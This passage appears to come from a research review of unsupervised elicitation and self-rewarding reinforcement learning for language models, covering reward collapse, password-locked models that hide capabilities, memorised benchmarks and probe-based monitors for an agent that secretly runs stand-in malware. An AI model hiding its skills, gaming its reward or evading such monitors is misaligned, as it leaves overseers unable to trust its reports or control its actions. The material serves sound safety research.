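| Correct rewards, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Reward model trained elsewhere | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Intuitor | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Length of the response | not applicable | −0.42 |

The two sets of reversed rewards contain the same number of errors, but only the errors that follow a rule train the model toward the wrong behavior. This also matters for reward models trained on a model's own preferences. If a base model tends to rate long answers higher, its mistakes will follow a pattern across thousands of pairs, and a larger batch won't cancel them out.

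Wilson and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter base model by majority vote. On 66 hard test problems, the model's most common answer was wrong at first. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. On the full test set, majority voting raised the share of problems with a correct majority among 64 attempts from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

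### How the training collapses

These gains don't last. He et al. trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems with majority voting. At first it did at least as well as the same model trained on correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They tried many settings for five rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

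The rewards failed in different ways, because something other than a correct answer can raise each of them:

| Reward | Another way to raise it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | give the same answer every time | slow decline |
| Self-certainty, as in Intuitor | make every next-token prediction sharper | slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | write fewer tokens | very short answers |
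| Low average uncertainty per token | repeat predictable words | repetitive padding |

The third reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003, so the model learns to write short responses. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but rewards the model for adding words that are easy to predict.

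Under self-certainty, the model declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs with Intuitor on two other small models in which accuracy on maths problems fell to zero while self-certainty rose.

Whether training collapses also depends on the model. With majority voting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model collapsed within 40 steps, while a small Qwen model that had already been trained on worked reasoning stayed stable. He et al. suggest the time to collapse as an efficient way to choose a base model, because among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training on correct answers. They define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the ones that correct answers would give, so the test as defined needs correct answers, although they say it doesn't.

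### One bias across many problems

More surprisingly, collapse was more likely with more training problems. When He and colleagues fixed training at 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently failed. Training on 32 problems improved results on other maths tests even when the problems were chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else.

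Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why more problems could make things worse. Imagine *N* yes-or-no questions, and let *z* be the model's log-odds of answering yes to one of them. Some of the model's parameters affect only that question, while others, such as a general tendency to say yes, affect all of them. On average, *z* then changes at the rate

(η/N) F(z) + ηλ² ⟨F⟩

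where η is the step size, F(z) is the push towards the question's current majority answer, ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all the questions, and λ is the strength of the shared tendency. The first term makes the model surer of its answer to each question separately. It shrinks as *N* grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves every answer the same way and doesn't shrink.

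If half of the questions lean towards yes and half towards no, the average push is zero. Random variation soon tips the balance slightly, say towards yes. With three attempts per question, questions on which the model's probability of yes is between about 21% and 79% amplify this shared bias, while more settled questions counteract it. The outcome depends on whether the individual questions settle before the shared bias grows too large. With more questions, each takes longer to settle, so the bias has more time to grow. In one set of simulations with more than about 536 questions, the model tended to give the same answer to everything, which earns a perfect reward from majority voting. Doubling λ reduced this threshold to between a quarter and a fifth of its size.

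Ding then tested the theory on a small network that compares the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. A version designed to have no shared tendency towards either answer never collapsed, but it did once Ding added a strong enough shared tendency. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, predictions of whether most runs would collapse, based on the network before training, were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

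These findings are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, who measured errors over the first 20 steps. The errors from different steps were nearly unrelated, but they added up slightly faster than errors in random directions would have. A small shared component could become important over hundreds of steps.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to reward the model for varying its answers across questions. In Ding's network, this stopped the model from giving every question the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which also derives the drift towards one shared answer, instead proposes blocking updates on the answer itself so that training changes only the reasoning that leads to it.

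Other remedies add a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a majority vote proposes an answer and a formal proof checker decides whether to reward it. He et al. had a model check its own arithmetic on puzzles where a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. This worked much better than rewarding low uncertainty. However, the base model needed the right prompt to be a useful checker, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both prompts they tried.

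A proof checker can't decide which of two answers is more helpful, but the assistant that Wen and colleagues trained had a different safeguard. Its reward model was finished before reinforcement learning began, so the assistant couldn't raise its reward by changing how its answers were judged, as a model can when its own votes set the reward. It could still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the production reward model used to evaluate the results would miss any mistakes that both reward models made.

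## Telling elicitation from teaching

Once internal coherence maximization has produced its labels, a developer can fine-tune the model on them exactly as in supervised fine-tuning. Both kinds of training adjust the same weights to minimize the same loss:

L = −(average of log p(y | x))

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to label y for example x. The loss is the same whoever supplied the label, but golden labels can contain information that the model lacks. When the model generates the labels, the only new information is what people add through the wording of the task and the consistency rules.

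Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always teach, though. Fifty golden verdicts on problems like Arnel's pencils may only point the model to a concept it already has, by showing it which question to answer. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a maths problem already determines its answer, so a label adds no information in the strict information-theoretic sense. Training can still change whether the model can work the answer out. "What the model already has" therefore includes calculations it can carry out as well as facts it has stored.

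### Reweighting the base model

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of reweighting what the base model would have written. Suppose a developer trains a model to earn as much reward R as possible, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model's probabilities p₀. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every answer y:

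R(y) − β log(q(y) / p₀(y))

Solving for the new probabilities q gives

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The majority-vote update in the last section is a special case. For any two answers *a* and *b*, the formula implies

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

Suppose the base model gives the correct answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 99% of the time. The correct answer starts with a disadvantage of log 99, or about 4.6, so it overtakes the wrong one only if its reward advantage divided by β exceeds 4.6. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, β has to be below about 0.22:

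| β | Probability of the correct answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 35.5% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The model could already produce the correct answer before training, and training only made it do so more often. But on a benchmark that counts only the model's most likely answer, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 would look like the model had suddenly gained a new ability.

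Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if R(y) is β times the logarithm of p_demo(y)/p₀(y), where p_demo(y) is how often answer y appears in the demonstrations. The base model's probabilities then cancel, leaving q = p_demo. This works for any demonstrations because a language model gives every text some probability above zero, even proofs it would practically never sample. The formula therefore describes teaching as easily as elicitation.

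Li and Liu separate the two with the idea of accessible support, which is the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice within some budget for sampling, search and training. They count training that makes those behaviours more reliable as elicitation, and training that enlarges the set as creation. They distinguish four situations:

- The model already gives the desired answer under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more consistent. Much training in format and style is like this.
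- The model gives the answer rarely, but it would turn up in a larger number of attempts. A reward can make it common.
- The answer lies behind a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Getting there takes search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.
- The answer is out of reach, and the model needs new data or a different learning process.

The boundary between elicitation and teaching depends on how many attempts the model gets. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 6% chance of appearing in 64 attempts, but will almost certainly appear in 10,000. Li and Liu accept this, and offer accessible support as an aid to diagnosis, with no single correct way to measure it.

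It is also awkward to apply to the judgements that most unsupervised elicitation deals with. A model that must answer "true" or "false" can produce either word, so two different attempts will always include the correct answer. The important question is whether the model can reach the right rule for choosing between them across many examples. Researchers have mostly studied this by changing the labels.

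### Labels with the same number of errors

Wen and colleagues gave Llama base models long prompts of worked examples, using either ICM's labels or equally accurate labels with errors placed at random. Test accuracy was substantially higher with ICM's labels.

Suppose each set has 90 correct labels and ten wrong ones. Some of the random errors will be on easy examples, such as a claim that Paris is in Germany labeled "true", and these make it harder to tell what the labels mean. ICM's errors are probably mostly on examples that the model itself would misjudge. The model would get similar test questions wrong even without those errors, so they barely lower its accuracy. Wen and colleagues similarly suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

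This is good evidence that the model applies a concept of its own to the examples. It is weaker evidence about which concept, because labels that followed a popular misconception would also be easier for the model to use than labels with scattered errors. The format may also have favoured ICM, because ICM searches for labels that a model can predict from many other labels in its prompt.

### A skill hidden on purpose

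Another approach is to count how many labels it takes to bring out a skill the model is known to have. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning on prompts without the password.

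On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving maths problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains far less information than a whole program. Demonstrations from one easily recognised group of problems also unlocked skills on other groups, and sometimes skills hidden behind a different password.

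Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked models trained on them outperformed the weaker model but often stayed well below their hidden level of performance, however many demonstrations they received. People would face the same problem if they had to demonstrate tasks that a model does better than they do. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the performance if someone could recognise good answers and the weak demonstrations gave the model a good enough start.

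These results show how quickly fine-tuning can bring out a skill. Other hidden skills may be harder to reach, because fine-tuning had hidden these ones, perhaps only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed this worry by getting broadly similar results on a toy task with models they had locked from the start of training.

### Ten times as many labels

By the earlier estimate, picking out a one-in-a-million concept takes about 20 bits. So if golden labels only identify a concept the model already has, a few thousand should be more than enough, and further labels should add little.

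GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labeled training examples as the original ICM experiments used. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on all the golden labels raised accuracy by about ten points over fine-tuning on the smaller sets. With the simpler unsupervised methods, a larger training set raised accuracy by less, and in most cases not at all. In some runs, accuracy fell to between 50 and 55% within one or two passes through the data.

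The additional golden labels may have taught the model something. Judging a solution without writing out any working is a skill, and training on more than 20,000 additional checked examples may improve it. A model that labels its own data has no source for this improvement. Wen and colleagues also expect a model's latent abilities to limit what an unsupervised method can achieve.

The labels may also have been pointing to a concept the model already had, but one narrower than correctness or helpfulness. Alpaca's labels reflect what particular annotators liked, and GSM8K's depend partly on another model's check of the working. Two concepts that agree on 98% of examples take many labels to separate, and fine-tuning doesn't use all the information in each label. In the multiple-choice exam with the password, it took hundreds of examples to recover a skill the model definitely had, though that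 is still far fewer than tens of thousands. Some of the ten points could also come from superficial patterns in the benchmark, such as phrases that tend to appear in wrong solutions.

A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the collapse, because it wouldn't make a model worse than it was before. In these runs the model relabelled its data between training steps, so its mistakes could feed back into later labels. Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the collapse by training on a fixed set of labels that the model generated once. But with two of the methods, training on the large fixed set gave no better accuracy than training on the small one, so an unstable training loop can't fully explain the gap. Adding more self-generated labels repeats the model's systematic mistakes, whereas adding more golden labels corrects them.

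When zero-shot labels were made consistent, using a fixed set did significantly worse than relabelling on small training sets. Nobody has tested ICM itself at this scale. It would be more informative to train a model on all the golden labels for one benchmark and test it on a different benchmark for the same concept. If the ten points carried over, surface habits and annotators' tastes would be poor explanations for them.

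### Has the model seen the answers?

A model may also do well after very little training because it has memorised the benchmark. Bringing out a memorised answer is elicitation of a sort, but it wouldn't help with new examples.

The near-chance zero-shot scores that Wen and colleagues cite don't rule out memorisation, for the reasons given earlier. Turning the questions into true-or-false claims doesn't rule it out either, because a model that has memorised that Arnel's boxes held five pencils can reject a solution that ends in 4 without following any of its steps.

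Wen and colleagues also cite *Spurious Rewards* (2026), which reports that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama models gained little or got worse, and Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that leaked answers are less of a problem for Llama.

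There is direct evidence that test problems leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, according to the summary of the debate in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's official chat format also lowered the base model's score so far that much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could do without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

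Even so, leaked answers may not be the only cause. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, samples several answers to each problem and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Within an update, it stops raising a word's probability once that probability has grown by a set factor, such as 1.2. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but a word with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. *Spurious Rewards* argues that random rewards therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason in code, which correlated with higher accuracy. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that about 65% of answers used code before training with spurious rewards and over 90% did afterwards.

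*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this mechanism, arguing that the bias is too small to matter and that stronger models gain because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers. The studies used different prompts, models and settings, so their results are hard to compare.

### Training with no information about correctness

Mao and colleagues investigated the puzzle by setting each reward with a coin toss. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from the model and its prompts. They trained versions of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its development. The arithmetic problems were synthetic, so the model couldn't have memorised them. The table shows the average gain in accuracy at three of these points. Mid-training is a later stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully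 chosen mix of text.

| Stage of training | Starting accuracy | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | not given | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | large | 26.8 points |

Starting accuracy is a poor predictor of what training can achieve. Two versions of the model both began at 3.5%, but when trained with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

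The last figure in the table, a gain of 26.8 points from random rewards, is less reliable than it looks. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve versions of the model from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than ten points. Identifying the best of eight runs would also require golden labels.

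In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the version from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The later version improved more regardless of which version had written the answers, so the difference came from the model being trained. It gained 4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of answers, and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. They also replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

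A prompt with no problem in it can be enough to bring out an ability, at least in some runs. The change may be shallow, and Mao and colleagues suggest that the model could simply be learning a more reliable way to write out answers. The result also weakens the argument from Qwen and Llama. A model can respond to random rewards without having seen the test, so neither a response nor the lack of one proves whether it has. The private data that Wen and colleagues used for their reward models remains better evidence.

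### One attempt or hundreds

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each final answer, elicits abilities the model already has or creates new ones. The checks provide outside information about correctness, so this training could in principle teach the model something new.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem each time, then

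pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model had become more reliable on problems that the base model could sometimes solve, but no longer solved some that the base model solved only rarely.

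Lucky guesses could inflate these numbers, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. The pattern was the same on programming tasks, where guessing is nearly impossible. For only two problems, they also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. Those solutions resembled the base model's own most likely ones.

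By contrast, in the same study, a model given supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outperformed its base model even when both had many attempts. This reverses the common view that models discover new abilities through reinforcement learning and only copy through supervised fine-tuning. Li and Liu argue that the source of the demonstrations matters more than the developer's choice of loss.

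Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would allow reinforcement learning to overtake the base model at every *k*.

### Putting skills together

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from tasks where the researchers control what the model has already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual operations on strings of characters but held back combinations of them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the operations, including in ways they hadn't trained on. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) describes a similar result for a small model whose entire pretraining data was known. After training that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far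 more attempts.

In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models that had mastered two maths skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both, and their accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy stayed near zero. But none of the training problems required both skills at once, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. In its experiments, training on combined tasks improved both the combinations and the separate skills, while training on the separate skills did little for the combinations.

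Practice on combinations doesn't always help either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five subproblems improved models only if their earlier supervised training had included chains of two, even when they could already solve each subproblem. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a better result for reinforcement learning. A small Llama model that first learned the separate skills and then practised combining them reached 36.9% on the hardest kind of new combination, compared with 10.5% for one fine-tuned directly on worked combinations.

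Combining skills can be surprisingly hard for a model that has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave base models with up to 8 billion parameters statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence with Bob's birth year, choosing from three years. The best models were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing vanished once the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. A model that gives a one-word verdict on a claim can't write out its reasoning either, so there may be little to elicit for judgements that require combining skills in this way.

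### Predicting which case applies

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can do beforehand. Qu proposes measuring two things before training. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each step when told which step to take, and the least reliable step sets the score.

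If both are high, training should mainly make existing solutions more common. If the model can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, its difficulty is in combining them. If it can't do the steps, it first needs to learn them from further pretraining or demonstrations.

Qu tested this on five-digit strings with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Starting from 47215, F gives 72154, and G then gives 02154. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Three small models received different supervised training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after the reinforcement learning:

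| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

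After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning, but Gemma improved. The training logs showed that before reinforcement learning, Gemma could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Measuring only on the test problems had missed these rare successes, which gave the algorithm something to reward.

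These results may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Whether a model learned to combine skills could depend on whether it happened to produce a few correct combinations early in training. The results also make it harder to separate elicitation from creation. With 100 worked combinations, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so the model could solve many problems in 64 attempts that it couldn't before. With a budget of a million attempts, the same change might count as reweighting solutions the model could already produce.

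Primitive coverage has not yet proved useful as a predictor. The models trained on F alone and then on 300 combinations used G correctly in some full solutions, but scored about zero when Qu tested G by itself. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support does. The models were also small and the task artificial, and in ordinary maths it is much less clear what the separate steps are.

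The six problems that Gemma could occasionally solve are the most informative for unsupervised elicitation. They were useful only because a program recognised the correct solutions. A majority vote would normally reject a correct answer that appeared once in 64 attempts. To benefit from such an answer without outside help, a model would have to recognise it as correct despite seldom producing it. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used could pick out some facts that a model seldom produced, but they had trained it on labels.

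## Testing whether the method found the intended concept

ICM did no better than guessing on the sun poems, which are a useful test because Wen and colleagues knew the hidden rule. A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B can surely detect whether a poem mentions the sun, so it had the concept, but nothing in the prompt or the poems indicated that this was the concept to use.

In other cases the model lacks the concept, as the smallest model probably did when it had to trace an ant's longer paths. A few labels can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. Two or three dozen labelled pairs should be enough to point a model to the concept of the sun, but labels for a few dozen ant paths won't teach it to trace new ones.

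Wen and colleagues say that the preference they tested, for poems with the sun in them, isn't "salient" to the model. Salience depends on the examples as well as the concept. If one poem in each pair repeated "sun" in every line, ICM might sort the poems by that word even if the prompt was about something else. Its actual labels may have followed an ordinary idea of good poetry rather than being random. If so, they would have predicted one another well and looked like a success to anyone who didn't know the intended rule.

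### Tests on less favourable data

Canavan and colleagues built datasets that contain a feature more salient than truth, far more examples of one class than the other, or questions with no definite answer. They used base models: Llama 3.1 8B for the distracting features and the unbalanced maths data, the 70B version for the unanswerable questions, and both for a set of computer commands. The models gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. The main methods were:

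- zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting with random labels, and bootstrapping;
- CCS, the principal-component method, and probes with random weights;
- an easy-to-hard probe, which they trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to the real task.

As ceilings for comparison, they also ran a prompt with golden examples and a probe trained on golden labels for the task itself. They didn't test ICM or any form of fine-tuning. Bootstrapping is the closest substitute, but the results may not carry over completely. For the probes, they used the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K. Choosing that layer requires labels, so someone without labels might get worse results.

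### Features that compete with truth

In the first test, each prompt showed a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem and claimed that the one shown first was more correct. Canavan and colleagues then added a remark from the user that a professor had given a certain answer, taken at random from one of the two solutions. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

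The professor's effect may partly reflect reasonable trust. Suppose a model would assign odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the first solution based on the solutions alone, and professors in its training text are right about such sums nine times out of ten. If the professor backs the second solution, the combined odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the second. The professor in this dataset is right only half the time, but a single prompt doesn't reveal that. Still, getting the professor's answer back doesn't help someone who wants to learn what a model can work out for itself.

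The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about leaning, the labels produced by every method followed leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, they still followed leaning more closely than accuracy, except with ensembles of principal-component probes (described below).

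Part of the reason could be that an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the facts to judge whether a senator's unemployment figure is right, but can easily predict which party would quote it. This is less of a problem in a third test, in which Canavan and colleagues asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, because a reader can tell that from the words alone. Most methods' labels still matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping was the exception, but no method avoided matching the more salient feature in both tests.

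Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalization, which had removed much of the effect of planted words in earlier experiments. It didn't appreciably improve CCS or the principal-component method on the problems that included the professor.

### Unbalanced data

Someone who looks for rare misconduct will have mostly innocent examples. This should be a particular problem for CCS because of the means it subtracts. If a share *q* of the claims is true, the variance that truth contributes after the subtraction, relative to a balanced set, is

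4q(1 − q)

With 99% true claims, about 4% remains. With 100%, nothing does, since every "Yes" text is then true and every "No" text false.

To test a realistic case, Canavan and colleagues used 3,438 command sequences from an earlier experiment called Ctrl-Z. In each sequence, an AI agent issues ten commands for a system-administration task. In about a third of them, the agent also downloads and runs a harmless stand-in for malware. They fitted the methods to sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then tested whether the methods ranked safe sequences above malicious ones on new tasks.

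When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model. The balance of the command sequences can't affect this probe because it never trains on them. On the 8B model it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, which they attribute to salient features such as length.

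Even 0.87 is a modest result for a monitor. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of the safe sequences catches about 23% of the malicious ones. If 100 of 10,000 sequences were malicious, the monitor would catch about 23 of them and wrongly flag about 99 safe ones.

The dataset also has a flaw that could inflate scores. In the original experiment, a weaker model sometimes replaced the agent's suspicious commands. Canavan and colleagues report that 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command from the weaker model, while none of the malicious ones do. A method that perfectly detected the weaker model's commands but could not detect malware would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2, or 0.79.

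The formula predicts that CCS and the principal-component method will fail when fitted to GSM8K solutions that are all right or all wrong. But after fitting to solutions that were all wrong, they ranked new solutions at least as well as after fitting to balanced data. They did much worse after fitting to solutions that were all right.

A possible explanation is that the relevant balance may be between the solutions the model classifies as correct and those it classifies as wrong. If it classifies 30% of the wrong solutions as correct, subtracting the means leaves 84% of the variance in its classifications. If it classifies 95% of the correct solutions as correct, only 19% remains. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that imbalance doesn't always make the method fail, and that an argument from the formula alone can be wrong about a particular dataset.

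### Questions without an answer

An elicitation method should also be unsure when the model has no basis for a verdict. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They wanted extreme scores for the maths and middling ones for the politics, and measured this by

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

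where G stands for the scores of the maths solutions, P for those of the political claims, and μ for the average of each group. Suppose that half of the maths solutions score +1 and half −1. Then:

| Scores of the political claims | Relative confidence | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|
| all 0 | 1.00 | unsure about politics |
| half +0.5, half −0.5 | 0.80 | less sure about politics |
| half +1, half −1 | 0.50 | equally sure about both |
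| all −2 | 0.33 | mainly separates politics from maths |

Every method without golden labels for the task stayed below 0.60, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.60 means the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated maths from politics. Bootstrapping judged the maths well but ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A probe trained on golden labels to score value claims at 0.5 did well, so the activations contained the information a better method would need.

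Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. Value claims look nothing like school maths, and a factual question slightly too hard for the model would be much more difficult to detect. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' forum post suggests putting the uncertainty into the claim, for example by asking whether the probability of an event is between 0.4 and 0.5. The method would then no longer need calibrated scores, but it would still have to judge the new claims correctly.

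### Easy labels and combined predictors

The easy-to-hard probe was the best method on unbalanced commands, but studies differ on how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy questions was often about as good as training on hard ones, even for hard test questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues were less optimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of models, divided each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, and fine-tuned seven chat models on one level at a time.

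Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to those it used. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on other easy ones, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large, some models did worse than they had before this training.

Kordi and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of which problems are easy for a model. The number of steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Someone who labels examples that seem easy to people may therefore pick ones that are hard for the model. However, these experiments trained chat models to answer questions, and a base model that only has to judge answers may benefit more from labels on easy examples.

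Canavan and colleagues tried to combine easy labels with unsupervised methods. In one version, they trained a single probe to minimise both the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard examples and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. They hoped that CCS would find the concepts present in the hard data and that the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones.

A simple model shows why this may not be enough. Let *t* be +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 for a left-wing claim and −1 for a right-wing one. Suppose that a probe's score is

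t + ks

Number comparisons have no political leaning, so *s* is 0 and the probe gets all of them right for any *k*. It classifies political claims by truth if *k* is between 0 and 1, and by leaning if *k* is greater than 1. The easy labels don't limit *k*, while the CCS loss rewards a wide separation between the two groups, which a larger *k* can provide.

More examples of the same easy kind can't fix this, and testing on such examples can't reveal it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu has a chat model play a game in which it should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On the ally's questions, the true answer is always the one the game requires. Two probes had perfect accuracy on new questions from the ally, but on the rival's questions their AUROCs for ranking true answers were 0.986 and 0.080. Ying and colleagues found a similar reversal in a probe trained on lies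 that reverse a user's expectations. It was almost perfect on such lies but scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

The other remedy is to combine many predictors in an ensemble, in the hope that at least one of them tracks truth. Canavan and colleagues added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the main directions along which the contrast pairs vary. They set the weights in two ways:

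- By consensus, each probe in turn gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise.
- By easy labels, a probe's weight grows exponentially with its AUROC on number comparisons. A probe that scores 0.9 there gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5.

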